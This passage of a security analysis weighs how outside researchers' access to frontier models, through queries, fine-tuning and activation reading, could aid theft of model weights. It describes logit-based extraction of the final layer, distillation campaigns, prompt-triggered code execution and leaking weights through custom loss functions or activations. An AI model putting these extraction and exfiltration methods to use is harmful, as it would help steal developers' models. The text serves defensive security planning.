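Even an amateur could have afforded most of these attacks, but the final layer is a small part of a model. In the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, it has 32,000 × 8,192 entries, or about 262 million, which is 0.4 percent of the weights, compared with about 2 percent in the 7-billion-parameter version. RAND doubts that even 1 percent of a model's weights would be meaningfully useful to a thief, though it warns that this may change. The hidden dimension also gives competitors a hint about the model's size, which developers often keep secret.

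Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract more than the final layer. The earlier layers combine their inputs in nonlinear ways, so counting independent directions no longer works. Researchers had previously extracted whole networks, but those were far smaller and simpler. Some of those methods change the input very slightly and measure how the output changes, which isn't practical with a language model because its input consists of whole tokens.

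OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response. The attack also works without log-probabilities, at roughly ten times the cost, so hiding them would not have been enough. Every version of the attack needs the logit bias. Removing the bias stops the attack, but it also removes a feature some people use to constrain a model's output or imitate the effects of fine-tuning. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes altering the logits slightly instead, and notes that major models no longer offer the queries the original attack relied on.

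*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of 25 classes of attack on hosted models, uses the 2024 result to illustrate exact extraction, which recovers a model's real parameters. The survey also describes how outsiders can use the same pattern in the logits to notice when a provider has updated a model. Neither finding gives an attacker anything close to a working copy. No method for extracting the deeper layers has been published, but this is only moderately reassuring, because a state that had one would have good reason to keep it secret.

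The experts may have disagreed partly because they understood "extraction" differently. Extracting one layer was easy in 2024, while extracting a whole frontier model still looks nearly infeasible. RAND's scores, which start to rise above 1 with OC4 attackers, are a reasonable compromise if they allow for secret methods.

Research access could make this attack easier. Carlini and colleagues used an API that returns every logit only as a teaching example because they knew of no commercial model that offered one. However, Hurel and colleagues list logits among the data that evaluators can get at AL2, a level that doesn't include a copy of the weights. If an evaluator's account returns every logit, an attacker using it doesn't need a logit bias and needs only slightly more queries than the model's hidden dimension, or thousands instead of millions.

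An attacker who has reached a model's weights by another route can also use the model's responses to smuggle them out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes an attacker who has already broken into the server that runs the model, then opens fake accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers sent to them. A research account would help such an attacker get the weights out if the developer had exempted it from monitoring, but it wouldn't help with the break-in.

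### Training an imitation

Distillation imitates a model's behavior without recovering its weights. The attacker sends the model many prompts, collects the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. The new model has different weights, and perhaps a different size, but behaves like the original on the kinds of task the prompts covered. Stealing the weight file would give the attacker all of the model's abilities, including ones they don't know about, whereas distillation only approximates the abilities they asked about and still requires them to pay for training. Developers also use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

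In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled its models through large-scale automated querying. Hurel and colleagues note that OpenAI alleged misuse of its API, not a break-in. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its Claude models, especially in coding and in using software tools. In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic described a larger campaign by people linked to Alibaba, according to a Taiwanese news report, 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a brief summary of a further disclosure in September, gives a much higher figure for an Alibaba operation, which may overlap with the one in the June letter.

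| Disclosed by Anthropic | Alleged operator | Accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Part of about 24,000 | Over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Part of about 24,000 | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Part of about 24,000 | Over 13 million |
| June 2026 | People linked to Alibaba | About 25,000 | Over 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | No figure | 151 million |

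Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations and uses them to argue for export controls on chips, but the US government makes similar accusations. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI name six Chinese companies that have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies say distillation has greatly shortened these companies' development times and cut their costs. The number of exchanges alone doesn't show how good the imitations are.

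Some distillers want the model's reasoning as well as its answers, because another model can learn from it how to work through a task. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes an operation that began in early July and targeted reasoning that OpenAI hides from users. The operators obtained it by manipulating their interactions with the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

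That makes some research accounts more valuable to a distiller than customer accounts. The AL1 access that Charnock and colleagues propose lets evaluators read a model's chain of thought, whereas Hurel and colleagues reserve the raw version for AL2. Under either proposal, an evaluator may be openly given the chain of thought that the operators in OpenAI's case had to obtain by trickery. Distillers have also posed as researchers. Anthropic lists security research programs, educational accounts and startup organizations as the routes that distillers most commonly exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

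RAND's 2024 estimate for OC3 attackers, a 20 to 40 percent chance, may now be too low for a well-funded company that wants a few specific abilities. The estimate is more plausible for a full imitation of a frontier model, because an OC3 budget wouldn't pay for a training run of that size. Developers have also improved their defenses. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. If that figure is right, the 2026 campaigns are a poor guide to how much an attacker could collect from Claude now.

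### Prompts that run code

Prompt-triggered code execution is possible because many models can run the code they write, or pass their output to another program that acts on it. RAND's example is MathGPT, an application that used GPT-3 to turn users' questions into Python code, which it then ran. An attacker used prompts to access the application's environment variables, settings that often include passwords and keys. The attacker could also make the application run code that never finished.

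This vector matters from SL1, but how much it threatens the weights depends on where the code runs. In a sandbox with no connection to the model's servers, the attacker needs at least one more flaw to reach the weights. On a machine that can read the weight file, a single prompt might be enough. An endpoint that only returns text is much safer, as long as the software behind it never treats the text as instructions.

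Evaluators often need a model to use tools, for example to test whether it can break into a network. The model can return a command as text, and the evaluator can execute it on their own isolated machine, so the developer's systems never run the code. The evaluator then has to contain whatever the model does. Most studies can probably work this way with little more than some added engineering.

### Stolen and forgotten logins

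Taking over a researcher's account is among the easiest attacks in RAND's catalog. RAND estimated that amateurs have a 40 to 60 percent chance of succeeding with exposed credentials, such as passwords and keys left where others can find them. For OC4 and OC5 attackers, the estimate is more than 80 percent. API keys are easy to expose because researchers put them in scripts that they share with colleagues or publish with their results. RAND cites a 2023 scan of the public Python package library that found 57 working keys for Amazon's cloud service.

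An attacker who steals a researcher's API key can only send the queries the researcher could, unless the key also opens other systems. The attacker can use those queries for distillation, extraction or attempts to run code, but still can't read a weight file. According to ClawBeat's summary, the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in September relied partly on illegally obtained API keys. A research account's key is more useful to an attacker the more the account can do that a customer's account can't.

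Accounts may also stay open after a project ends. Hurel and colleagues call this access persistence and treat it as a risk across every kind of access. Once the researchers have moved on, nobody is likely to notice that someone else is using the account. Hurel and colleagues give the example of a contractor that left a folder of guidance for fine-tuning Anthropic's models open to anyone, though this shows careless handling of sensitive material more than lingering access, and no one appears to have misused the folder.

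Developers can easily fix this by having a researcher's key expire when the project ends. RAND's SL2 benchmark includes frequent removal of permissions that people no longer need, and its SL3 benchmark rules out persistent access to the more sensitive interfaces. Expiry mainly inconveniences researchers who want to repeat a test later, and the developer can issue them a new key.

### Released and unreleased models

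If a model is already on sale, one more account adds little risk. Anthropic found one network of resellers managing more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. An attacker who can open that many accounts doesn't need to steal an evaluator's account unless it offers something extra, such as full logits, raw reasoning, higher limits or an exemption from monitoring. When a researcher asks to study a released model, the developer should assess those extras.

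Before a model is released and has customers, evaluators' accounts may be the only way to query it from outside the company. Anyone who gains access to one of these accounts can start distilling the model early. Early access is clearly useful to a competitor: when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If the developer is holding the model back because it is dangerous, even a partial imitation could spread abilities that the developer had chosen not to release.

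The endpoint is a second source of risk. It connects the internet to weights that previously had no outside connection, and software built for a few evaluators may have undiscovered flaws. Reusing the software that already serves released models would avoid much of this risk, since it has faced many more attacks.

Unreleased models have one security advantage. With perhaps a dozen outside accounts, the developer knows who owns each one and roughly how it should be used, and an attacker can't register a thousand more.

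### What the defenses cost researchers

Several measures in RAND's higher benchmarks apply directly to queries. RAND considers AI-specific defenses less reliable than most of its other measures. The effects on research listed in this table are inferences from how each measure works.

| Measure | Level | What it does | Likely cost to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on inferences per credential | SL3 | Caps how fast one login can query the model | Large test suites and searches for rare behavior take longer |
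| Query monitoring and blocking | SL3 | Looks for jailbreaks, dangerous topics, distillation and unusual volumes | Safety tests set off alarms, and the developer can see the test questions |
| Output reconstruction | SL4 | Randomly alters outputs, for example by adding noise to log-probabilities | Precise measurements become less reliable |

RAND estimates that extracting all the weights would likely take months at a limit of 100 tokens per second. That looks very conservative if the API returns only text, because a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, and a single account would need roughly 150 years to receive a terabyte. But 25,000 accounts could together receive the same amount in a little over two days. A cap on everything leaving the model's servers, which RAND adds at SL4, therefore protects better against bulk theft than a limit on each account.

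Limits on each login are even less effective against distillation. The campaign in Anthropic's June letter lasted 45 days and averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day, well within what an ordinary customer might send. RAND's SL3 benchmark therefore also calls for monitoring total activity across all users.

With an unreleased model, an attacker has only a few accounts, so per-account limits work much better. They would make a campaign on MiniMax's scale very hard to hide. They wouldn't necessarily stop one as small as DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, since an evaluator who asks 1,500 questions 100 times each sends just as many. They also wouldn't stop someone with full logits from recovering the final layer, which takes only thousands of queries.

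Monitoring creates the most awkward conflict with research, because an evaluator who tests whether a model will help make a weapon has to ask about weapons. RAND's benchmark would have the developer detect and block such questions, but AL1 access includes the ability to turn safety filters off. RAND also says that sufficiently capable models should have no separate API that bypasses the monitoring or limits on their interfaces. Read strictly, that could rule out some endpoints evaluators ask for. A sensible compromise would be for the developer to turn off blocking for an evaluator's approved topics but keep recording the queries and watching for signs of distillation. The developer would still see the test questions, so evaluators who need to keep them secret would want someone independent to review the records.

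Output reconstruction matters most to researchers who study probabilities. Carlini and colleagues found that enough noise would defeat their attack, but warned that it could make the model less useful. Researchers and attackers can both average out independent noise by repeating each query, but not noise that stays the same for each prompt. People who only read the model's answers will hardly notice noise in its log-probabilities, so developers could reserve exact values for the few projects that need them.

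### The level at which queries become the weakest path

Below SL5, an ordinary text endpoint is probably not the easiest way to steal the weights, provided the developer keeps any code the model runs away from them. Without that separation, the endpoint could be the easiest way from SL1 onward, whether customers or researchers use it. With it, an attacker needs an extraction method that nobody has published, while bribery and attacks on suppliers are already known to work. RAND gives OC5 attackers a 40 to 60 percent chance of making progress through extraction, so a developer aiming for SL5, where most copies of the weights sit on isolated networks, can't dismiss that risk.

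Giving researchers full, unaltered logits lowers the security level to SL4. OC4 is the first attacker class that RAND gives more than a minimal chance of succeeding at model extraction, and exact logits bypass the output reconstruction that SL4 requires. The published attack would still recover only the final layer, so this rating is a cautious judgment that allows for methods that may exist in secret.

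At SL3, queries become the weakest point in a model's defenses against imitation, because RAND first considers distillation feasible at that level and an imitator has little to work with besides the model's answers. Customer accounts already create this weakness for a public model, so a researcher adds little to it, but for an unreleased model the evaluators' accounts create it. Strict limits and monitoring make a large distillation campaign much harder, but a small one aimed at a few valuable abilities could still pass for an evaluation.

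## Fine-tuning a model through an API

Fine-tuning, unlike querying, changes the model. The researcher supplies examples or a way of scoring answers, and the developer's machines adjust the model to fit them. The weights stay on the developer's servers, but the researcher influences a process that reads and may rewrite them. How much this helps someone steal the weights depends on what the training service sends back and whether any of the researcher's code runs next to the weights.

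### Training methods and what leaves the server

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of the answers it should give. Google Cloud says the process adjusts the weights to minimize the difference between the model's predictions and the correct labels, a difference measured by the loss. Language models usually use cross-entropy loss, which sums the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to each correct token. A correct token assigned a probability of 50 percent adds 0.69 to the loss, while one assigned 90 percent adds 0.11. The training software calculates how each weight affects the loss and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

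In reinforcement fine-tuning, the researcher supplies a grader instead of correct answers. The model attempts each task, the grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. VentureBeat describes OpenAI's version as a feedback loop that adapts the model to the customer's goals. If the grader is a program that the developer runs, the developer has to isolate it like any other outside code.

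Either method can change every weight in the model, which is called full fine-tuning, or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains small add-on matrices, known together as an adapter. Where the original model multiplies an input x by a large matrix W, the tuned model computes

output = Wx + BAx

and training changes only A and B. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. With a rank of 16, A is 16 × 8,192 and B is 8,192 × 16, so together they hold about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* says LoRA costs less and needs less data, while full fine-tuning can reach higher quality.

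The safest services return only the tuned model's answers. Others also return loss values or token probabilities, and some let the researcher download the result of the tuning. With full fine-tuning, that download is a copy of the model with slightly altered weights. An adapter is far less useful to a thief because it doesn't contain the original model's weights and doesn't work without them.

An adapter still carries some information about the model. B normally starts at zero. After one step of plain gradient descent on a single token, a layer's B is proportional to the gradient at that layer's output multiplied by Ax, a compressed form of the layer's activations. Someone who downloads the adapter therefore gets a partial view of the model's internals at every layer the adapter covers. Whether an attacker could reconstruct weights from many such adapters is an open question. A developer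 can avoid this risk by keeping adapters on its own servers, and most evaluators only need to query the tuned model.

### RAND's certified interface

RAND's SL3 benchmark stops even authorized staff from reading the weights directly. They have to use a permitted interface, and one design that RAND recommends, interface alternative A, consists of functions that the security team has reviewed and certified as hard to abuse for extracting the full weights. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests a forward pass and a backward pass that expose only the two ends of the model. Training with them would work roughly like this:

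1. The researcher sends the embeddings of a training example, which are the lists of numbers that represent its tokens. The server runs the model and returns the results from the final layer.
2. The researcher's computer compares those results with the desired answer, calculates the loss, and works out how a change in each result would change it.
3. The researcher sends these gradients to the server, which carries them backward through the model and uses them to update the weights.
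4. The server returns the gradients for the input embeddings and nothing from the layers in between.

The researcher can use any loss function, because they calculate it on their own computer. The input gradients also help testers search for prompts that make the model fail. This access gives evaluators much of what they want from AL3 without letting them read activations.

RAND would allow only trusted researchers to use these two functions, and the restriction makes technical sense. An ordinary API accepts only whole tokens, which rules out extraction methods that depend on tiny changes to the input. An interface that accepts embeddings removes that obstacle, because an attacker can change their numbers by any amount. If a model were a single matrix, an attacker could read its first column by sending an input with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere. This doesn't work on real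 models, which have many nonlinear layers, and the methods that use tiny changes have worked only on much smaller networks, so a security team might still reasonably certify the interface.

### Why an arbitrary loss function can leak the weights

A function can leak a model's weights without copying the whole file at once. RAND points out that code that reads a single weight by its position can be run repeatedly until it has read them all. It also warns that an engineer can easily extract the weights using code that runs the model with an arbitrary loss function and returns the loss.

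RAND doesn't spell out the method, but the simplest one uses the loss function, which is a program that produces a number. That number normally depends on the model's answers, but training software often lets the program read the weights too, because a common technique adds a penalty for large weights. A dishonest user could then define the loss as the value of the first weight, then the second, and so on, and the service would return each weight as a loss.

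Someone who used the loss function to read one weight per request, at 100 requests per second, would need more than 300 years to read a trillion weights. If each request contained 10,000 examples and returned a separate loss for each, it would take about 12 days. Limiting the number of values returned therefore slows extraction a lot, but preventing the loss function from accessing the weights is more reliable.

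A loss function that receives only token probabilities is much less dangerous. At worst, a user can set the loss equal to one of those probabilities, which reveals no more than a query that returns probabilities. The function can't access the weights if it runs on the researcher's computer, but if it runs on the developer's server, the developer must prevent it from reading anything except the probabilities.

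This gives a rough ranking of tuning designs by how much they could help a thief, from least to most.

| Design | What the researcher controls | What the researcher could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed recipe | Training data, a grader and a few settings | The tuned model's answers |
| Custom loss on the researcher's computer | How the loss is calculated from token probabilities | Token probabilities, which can reveal the final layer |
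| Custom training loop using certified functions | Every training step | Whatever the functions return, such as final-layer results and input gradients |
| Custom loss or training loop running beside the weights | Code on the developer's server | Potentially every weight |

OpenAI's fine-tuning API is an example of a fixed recipe. Users choose settings such as the batch size and a multiplier for the learning rate, and for reinforcement fine-tuning they also supply a grader. OpenAI's software controls the rest of the training process.

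The risk of theft depends more on where the code runs than on how much freedom the researcher has. A complete training loop on a researcher's laptop can expose less than one custom loss function on the developer's server. Charnock and colleagues put fine-tuning with a custom loss function in AL3, alongside full access to activations. Judged only by the risk of theft, a custom loss function that runs on the researcher's computer is closer to AL2.

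### What Tinker exposes and withholds

Tinker is a training service from the AI company Thinking Machines. According to its overview page, *Tinker*, users write a custom training loop on an ordinary computer, and the company's servers do the heavy computation. The service tunes only open-weight models, from 1 billion to more than 1 trillion parameters, and uses LoRA. The company believes LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning for many important uses, especially reinforcement learning.

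The main operations come from the current API reference, Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*, and from the overview.

| Operation | What the server does | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| `forward` | Runs the model on examples | Outputs and a loss |
| `forward_backward` | Runs the model and calculates gradients for training | Outputs, a loss and possibly gradients |
| `optim_step` | Updates the tuned model with those gradients | A response when the update is done |
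| `sample` | Generates answers from the tuned model | The answers |
| `save_state` | Stores a checkpoint on the server | The checkpoint's location |
| `save_weights_external` | Exports the tuned weights for use in other software | The location of the exported weights |

We say "possibly" because the company's documentation is inconsistent. The API reference says `forward_backward` returns gradients, but Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* lists only token log-probabilities and a total loss as outputs. The difference would matter for a closed model, because the adapter's gradients would reveal much the same information as a downloaded adapter, at every step.

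Tinker can also train with a loss function that it never sees. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* explains the method, which a small example makes clearer. Suppose the user wants the loss to be the sum of the squared log-probabilities, and the server returns log-probabilities of −1 and −2 for two tokens. The user's computer calculates a loss of 1 + 4 = 5. It also calculates how quickly the loss changes with each log-probability, which gives −2 and −4, and sends those two numbers to the server. The server then trains on a substitute loss:

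substitute loss = −2 × (first log-probability) − 4 × (second log-probability)

At that point the substitute has exactly the same gradient as the user's own loss, so it changes the model the same way. The method needs 50 percent more computation than a built-in loss and can take up to three times as long. Fireworks AI documents a compatible API that divides the work the same way.

This interface is narrower than RAND's alternative A. In the documented examples, the user sends tokens instead of embeddings and gets back log-probabilities for chosen tokens instead of the final layer's full output. No training operation is described as returning activations or input gradients. If a developer offered the interface for a closed model, an attacker could still recover the final layer. Users can request log-probabilities for several tokens of their choice at each position, so the attacker wouldn't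 need the logit bias that the published attack on OpenAI's models needed.

Newer versions of Tinker can also run some custom losses on the server in a single pass. These functions still receive only log-probabilities, but because they run on the server, the developer of a closed model would now have to be sure that they couldn't reach anything else on the machine.

Tinker is good evidence that researchers can do flexible work through a narrow interface, but weak evidence that such an interface can prevent the theft of model weights, because anyone can already download the base models. A developer adapting the design for a closed model would have to remove the export function and should probably set an expiry date for checkpoints, which Tinker keeps indefinitely unless the user chooses otherwise.

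### What frontier developers offer

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, compared the fine-tuning that leading developers offered. Anthropic offered supervised fine-tuning only for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, through Amazon's Bedrock service. OpenAI offered it for three GPT-4.1 models and also offered reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini. Google offered supervised fine-tuning for several Gemini models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, its flagship at the time. Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had released the weights of their leading models, so outsiders could fine-tune them however they liked.

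OpenAI has since restricted access to fine-tuning. Its *Deprecations* says that the company closed self-serve fine-tuning in May 2026 to organizations that had never used it. In July it shut out those that hadn't run a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from January 6, 2027, no customer will be able to start a new fine-tuning job. OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of o4-mini and its tuned versions for October 23, 2026. Customers can keep using other tuned models until OpenAI retires their base models.

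Anthropic's fine-tuning offer has barely changed since Amazon opened the service for Claude 3 Haiku in late 2024. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Haiku as Anthropic's most compact model, and AWS still listed it for fine-tuning in mid-2026, alongside several of Amazon's own Nova models. Google seems to have kept expanding its offer. StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026), a short news summary, reports that Google's documentation covers Gemini 3.5 Flash as well as the 2.5 series.

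An evaluator who wants to fine-tune a new frontier model from OpenAI or Anthropic needs a special arrangement. A developer that meets SL3 already has permitted interfaces for its own staff and could let outside evaluators use them, so the arrangement needn't require new, little-tested software.

### Removing safeguards is misuse, not theft

The best-known danger of fine-tuning is that it can undo a model's safety training. Someone who trains a model on examples of harmful answers may end up with a version that helps with requests the original refused. This could do serious damage, but the user doesn't have the weights, so the developer can still screen the training data, test the tuned model, delete it and close the account.

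RAND's security levels don't cover misuse, so a developer could meet SL4 while running a tuning service that lets customers remove every safeguard. The matrix by Hurel and colleagues rates manipulation and theft separately. It rates the ability to change a model's internals HIGH for manipulation but only MED for theft. These ratings fit their definitions, since changing the model is the main way to manipulate it but only contributes to stealing it.

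The two risks do overlap in a few ways. An attacker who can train a model to produce an exact string of text has a better chance of exploiting software that runs the model's output as code. Training could also teach a model to include its hidden reasoning in its answers, which would make them more valuable for distillation. Developers can limit the first problem by running tuned models in an isolated environment without access to internal tools. The second requires the same monitoring as ordinary queries.

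Evaluators often need to remove a model's safeguards. If a developer refuses to allow this, it should say whether it fears misuse of the model or theft of its weights, because tighter weight security won't reduce misuse, and screening the training data for dangerous topics won't stop a loss function from reading the weights.

### The level at which fine-tuning becomes the weakest path

RAND's SL3 benchmark explicitly allows certified fine-tuning, so fine-tuning of this kind shouldn't be the weakest path at that level. An OC3 attacker would have to find an extraction method that the security team had missed, and bribing an employee looks easier. This holds for fixed recipes and for custom losses that run on the researcher's computer. It also holds for alternative A if the developer protects researchers' logins as carefully as its staff's.

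At SL4, a software interface of this kind probably becomes the weakest path. RAND no longer trusts software alone at that level, so it requires all outside connections to pass through specialized hardware that can't run arbitrary code and offers only a simple API, with fine-tuning included only "if necessary". RAND also calls for confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory and proves which code is running. That code may output only the model's response, which on a strict reading rules out the input gradients that alternative A returns. A fixed recipe would be easier to fit into such hardware, and would then probably remain secure enough until SL5.

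SL4's limit on how much data may leave the protected machines would also restrict adapter downloads. RAND suggests a yearly limit of perhaps 5 percent of the size of the weights. If each adapter is 0.4 percent of that size, 12 downloads a year would nearly reach the limit.

At SL5, RAND wants the hardware to restrict the loss function and other settings tightly enough that nobody could extract the weights, even with all the tuning and queries expected over the device's lifetime. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device and listed preventing extraction through gradients as an unsolved problem. Until someone builds one, any fine-tuning by outsiders could plausibly be the least protected route to the weights at that level.

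Uncertified fine-tuning becomes insecure at a much lower security level. If a researcher's loss function can read the weights, anyone with the researcher's login and ordinary programming skills can copy them. This makes uncertified fine-tuning the least protected route to the weights at SL3, where the attackers include insiders. It may already be the least protected route at SL2. The SL2 benchmark lets only relevant employees use code that can access the weights, and requires them to log in with hardware security keys. If an outside researcher can use such code with only an API key, an OC2 attacker needs to steal only that key.

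## Reading activations and running custom code remotely

The laboratory that asked to read a model's activations wants data that a fine-tuning service doesn't need to return. Interpretability researchers record a model's internal values while it processes text, and they often edit those values to see what happens. For example, if a model seems to represent that it is being tested, a researcher can erase that signal partway through a run and check whether the answer changes. Researchers usually write their own code for this work and revise it many times a day.

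When researchers work remotely, the developer can send them the model's activations, or it can run their code on its own servers and send back the results. Sending activations reveals information about the weights, while running the code puts an outsider's program on a machine that can read the weight file.

### What activations and gradients reveal

Much of a model's work consists of multiplying lists of numbers by matrices of weights. Suppose a tiny layer turns two input values into two output values, using four weights a, b, c and d:

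output 1 = (a × input 1) + (b × input 2)

output 2 = (c × input 1) + (d × input 2)

Someone who sees the exact inputs and outputs for one token has two equations and four unknown weights. A second token adds two more equations, and the four equations determine the four weights unless the second token's inputs are a multiple of the first's. Similarly, a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns has about 67 million weights, and each token supplies 8,192 equations, so 8,192 sufficiently varied tokens supply one equation per weight.

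Gradients carry similar information. To trace an error backward through a layer, the software multiplies the gradients at the layer's output by the same weights to get the gradients at its input. Anyone who sees both sets of gradients gets additional equations for the weights from every token.

Real layers are harder to work out than this. Between the points where researchers usually record activations, a model applies several matrices separated by nonlinear steps, and it rounds its results. The count shows only that the recorded values contain enough information in principle, not how hard the equations would be to solve.

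The amount of text involved is small. Meta's open model Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with a width of 8,192, and each layer has roughly 860 million weights. About 105,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, would supply as many equations as there are weights in each layer, and the same tokens would work for all 80 layers at once. An honest interpretability project could easily record more, so the volume alone wouldn't look suspicious.

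At 2 bytes per value, those recordings would take about 137 GB, almost the same as the model's own weights. The sizes are similar because each recorded value supplies one equation, and there is one equation per weight. An attacker who uses activations therefore has to move roughly as much data as one who copies the file, so a limit on outgoing data restricts both.

Without such a limit, this access probably lowers the level at which model extraction becomes a concern. Extraction through ordinary queries first becomes relevant at SL4. But someone who can read the values between layers can study each layer separately rather than the whole model at once, and if they can also edit those values, they can choose a layer's inputs. If this access raises the OC3 score from 1 to even 2, extraction becomes relevant at SL3 under RAND's rule.

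A developer could make the equations harder to solve by returning values from only a few widely spaced layers, or by rounding the values heavily. Many probes would still work, but researchers who trace how one layer's features turn into the next layer's would lose much of what they need.

### Arbitrary code with a cap on its output

RAND points out that popular interpretability software gives users full access to the weights, so using it in the usual way meets none of the interface options that the SL3 benchmark permits. Certified functions (alternative A) are too rigid for much interpretability research. Alternative B is more flexible because it lets authorized users run any code on a secure server that holds the weights, though the server strictly limits how much data can leave.

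In RAND's example, the server has one connection that only accepts code and data and another that only returns results, at no more than 400 KB per hour. Over a year that comes to

400 KB × 24 hours × 365 days = 3.5 GB

or 0.35 percent of a 1 TB model. This is comfortably below the ceiling RAND suggests, which is 1 percent of the size of the weights per year for all users together. RAND describes the rate as about 100 bits per second, but 400 KB per hour is about 111 bytes per second, or 890 bits, so it probably meant bytes.

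RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a monthly quota of 1 GB and setting a hard limit on the number of accounts, for example 50. These limits are much looser. In a year, one account could take out 12 GB, more than 1 percent of a 1 TB model, and fifty accounts could take out 600 GB. Elsewhere in the same benchmark, RAND allows up to 100 people this kind of access. If each had the same quota, together they could take out 1.2 TB a year, more than the whole model.

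The thief may not need the whole terabyte, either. Models still perform decently when each weight takes up 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the size to a quarter. Many large models are also mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. RAND warns that a portion of the weights, such as 25 percent, might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Together, these two reductions would shrink 1 TB to about 63 GB. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the file size, and preferably even less.

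The next table applies the tenfold discount to the limits in RAND's benchmarks, including the stricter levels.

| Limit | Data out per year | Share of a 1 TB model | Share of a 100 GB effective model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3: one server at 400 KB per hour | 3.5 GB | 0.35% | 3.5% |
| SL3: 1 percent of the weights per year | 10 GB | 1% | 10% |
| SL3: one account with 1 GB per month | 12 GB | 1.2% | 12% |
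| SL4: 5 percent of the weights per year | 50 GB | 5% | 50% |
| SL3: 50 accounts with 1 GB per month each | 600 GB | 60% | Six full copies |
| SL5: 50 GB per month from an isolated network | 600 GB | 60% | Six full copies |

At SL5, several people have to review and approve each transfer, and transfers are rare, which helps explain why its figure looks oddly generous. RAND also seems to have had larger models in mind. A developer should recalculate all of these limits for its own model.

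If the model's effective size is 100 GB, a ceiling of 1 percent per year allows 1 GB, which a single account would reach in its first month. An attacker would need nine accounts to take all 100 GB within a year (9 × 12 GB = 108 GB). All 50 accounts together could do it in two months. One account would need more than eight years, by which time the model would be badly out of date.

Nine researchers are unlikely to conspire, but an attacker who breaks into a university's login system could take over nine accounts at once. Better compression would further reduce the number of accounts needed. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* reports compression rates of 16 to 100 times, so even RAND's tenfold discount may be too small.

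A shared cap on all data leaving the server is therefore safer than a quota for each person, and it works without knowing which accounts an attacker controls. But if 50 researchers share 1 GB a year, each gets only 20 MB.

### How much research fits under the cap

For a model shaped like Llama 3 70B, the activations for a single token take up

80 layers × 8,192 values × 2 bytes = 1.3 MB

At the server cap of 400 KB per hour, sending one token's activations from all layers takes more than three hours. A monthly quota of 1 GB covers about 760 tokens, or roughly 570 words. A researcher who needs only one layer can get 24 tokens per hour under the server cap, or about 61,000 per month under the quota.

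That is still far too little for some common methods, such as training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into more interpretable features. One layer's activations for a billion tokens of training data would take up 16 TB, sixteen times the size of a 1 TB model, and no sensible cap would let a laboratory download that much.

The way out is to run the analysis next to the weights and export only the results, which are often tiny:

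- A simple probe for one layer is a list of about 8,192 numbers, or 16 KB. The server could send 24 of them in an hour.
- An experiment that edits each of 80 layers at each of 100 positions in a text, and records one number each time, also produces 16 KB.
- A sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features takes up about 2 GB, but it can stay on the server while the researcher receives a description of the features and some examples.

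Some of these results are safer than others. Nobody can tell by inspecting a 16 KB file whether it contains a probe or 8,192 stolen weights. But stealing 100 GB this way would take about six million files, so the cap still protects the model even if reviewers miss every fake probe.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a nonprofit task force that includes security staff from frontier laboratories, uses the same approach. It puts interpretability work inside "weight enclaves", isolated networks that hold the most sensitive models. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and the draft suggests aggregating results or extracting only the necessary information before a transfer. All code must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it runs there.

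The signing requirement may hurt research more than the cap. Interpretability researchers often don't know what they're looking for until they have examined the activations, and if each review takes a day, an afternoon of small experiments would take several weeks. Developers could reduce the delay by letting researchers write and debug code on an open model first. They could also approve a set of standard operations in advance and let researchers choose the settings.

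Even when each operation is approved, harmless-looking requests could add up to a copy of the weights, as in the arbitrary-loss example. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current confidential-computing systems have no mechanism to prevent it. An output cap helps here too, because it limits the total output whether or not anyone recognizes the pattern.

### The dispute over output limits

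Some of RAND's experts considered rate limits an extremely useful defense that would barely restrict legitimate use, while others thought the limits wouldn't work and would severely harm legitimate use.

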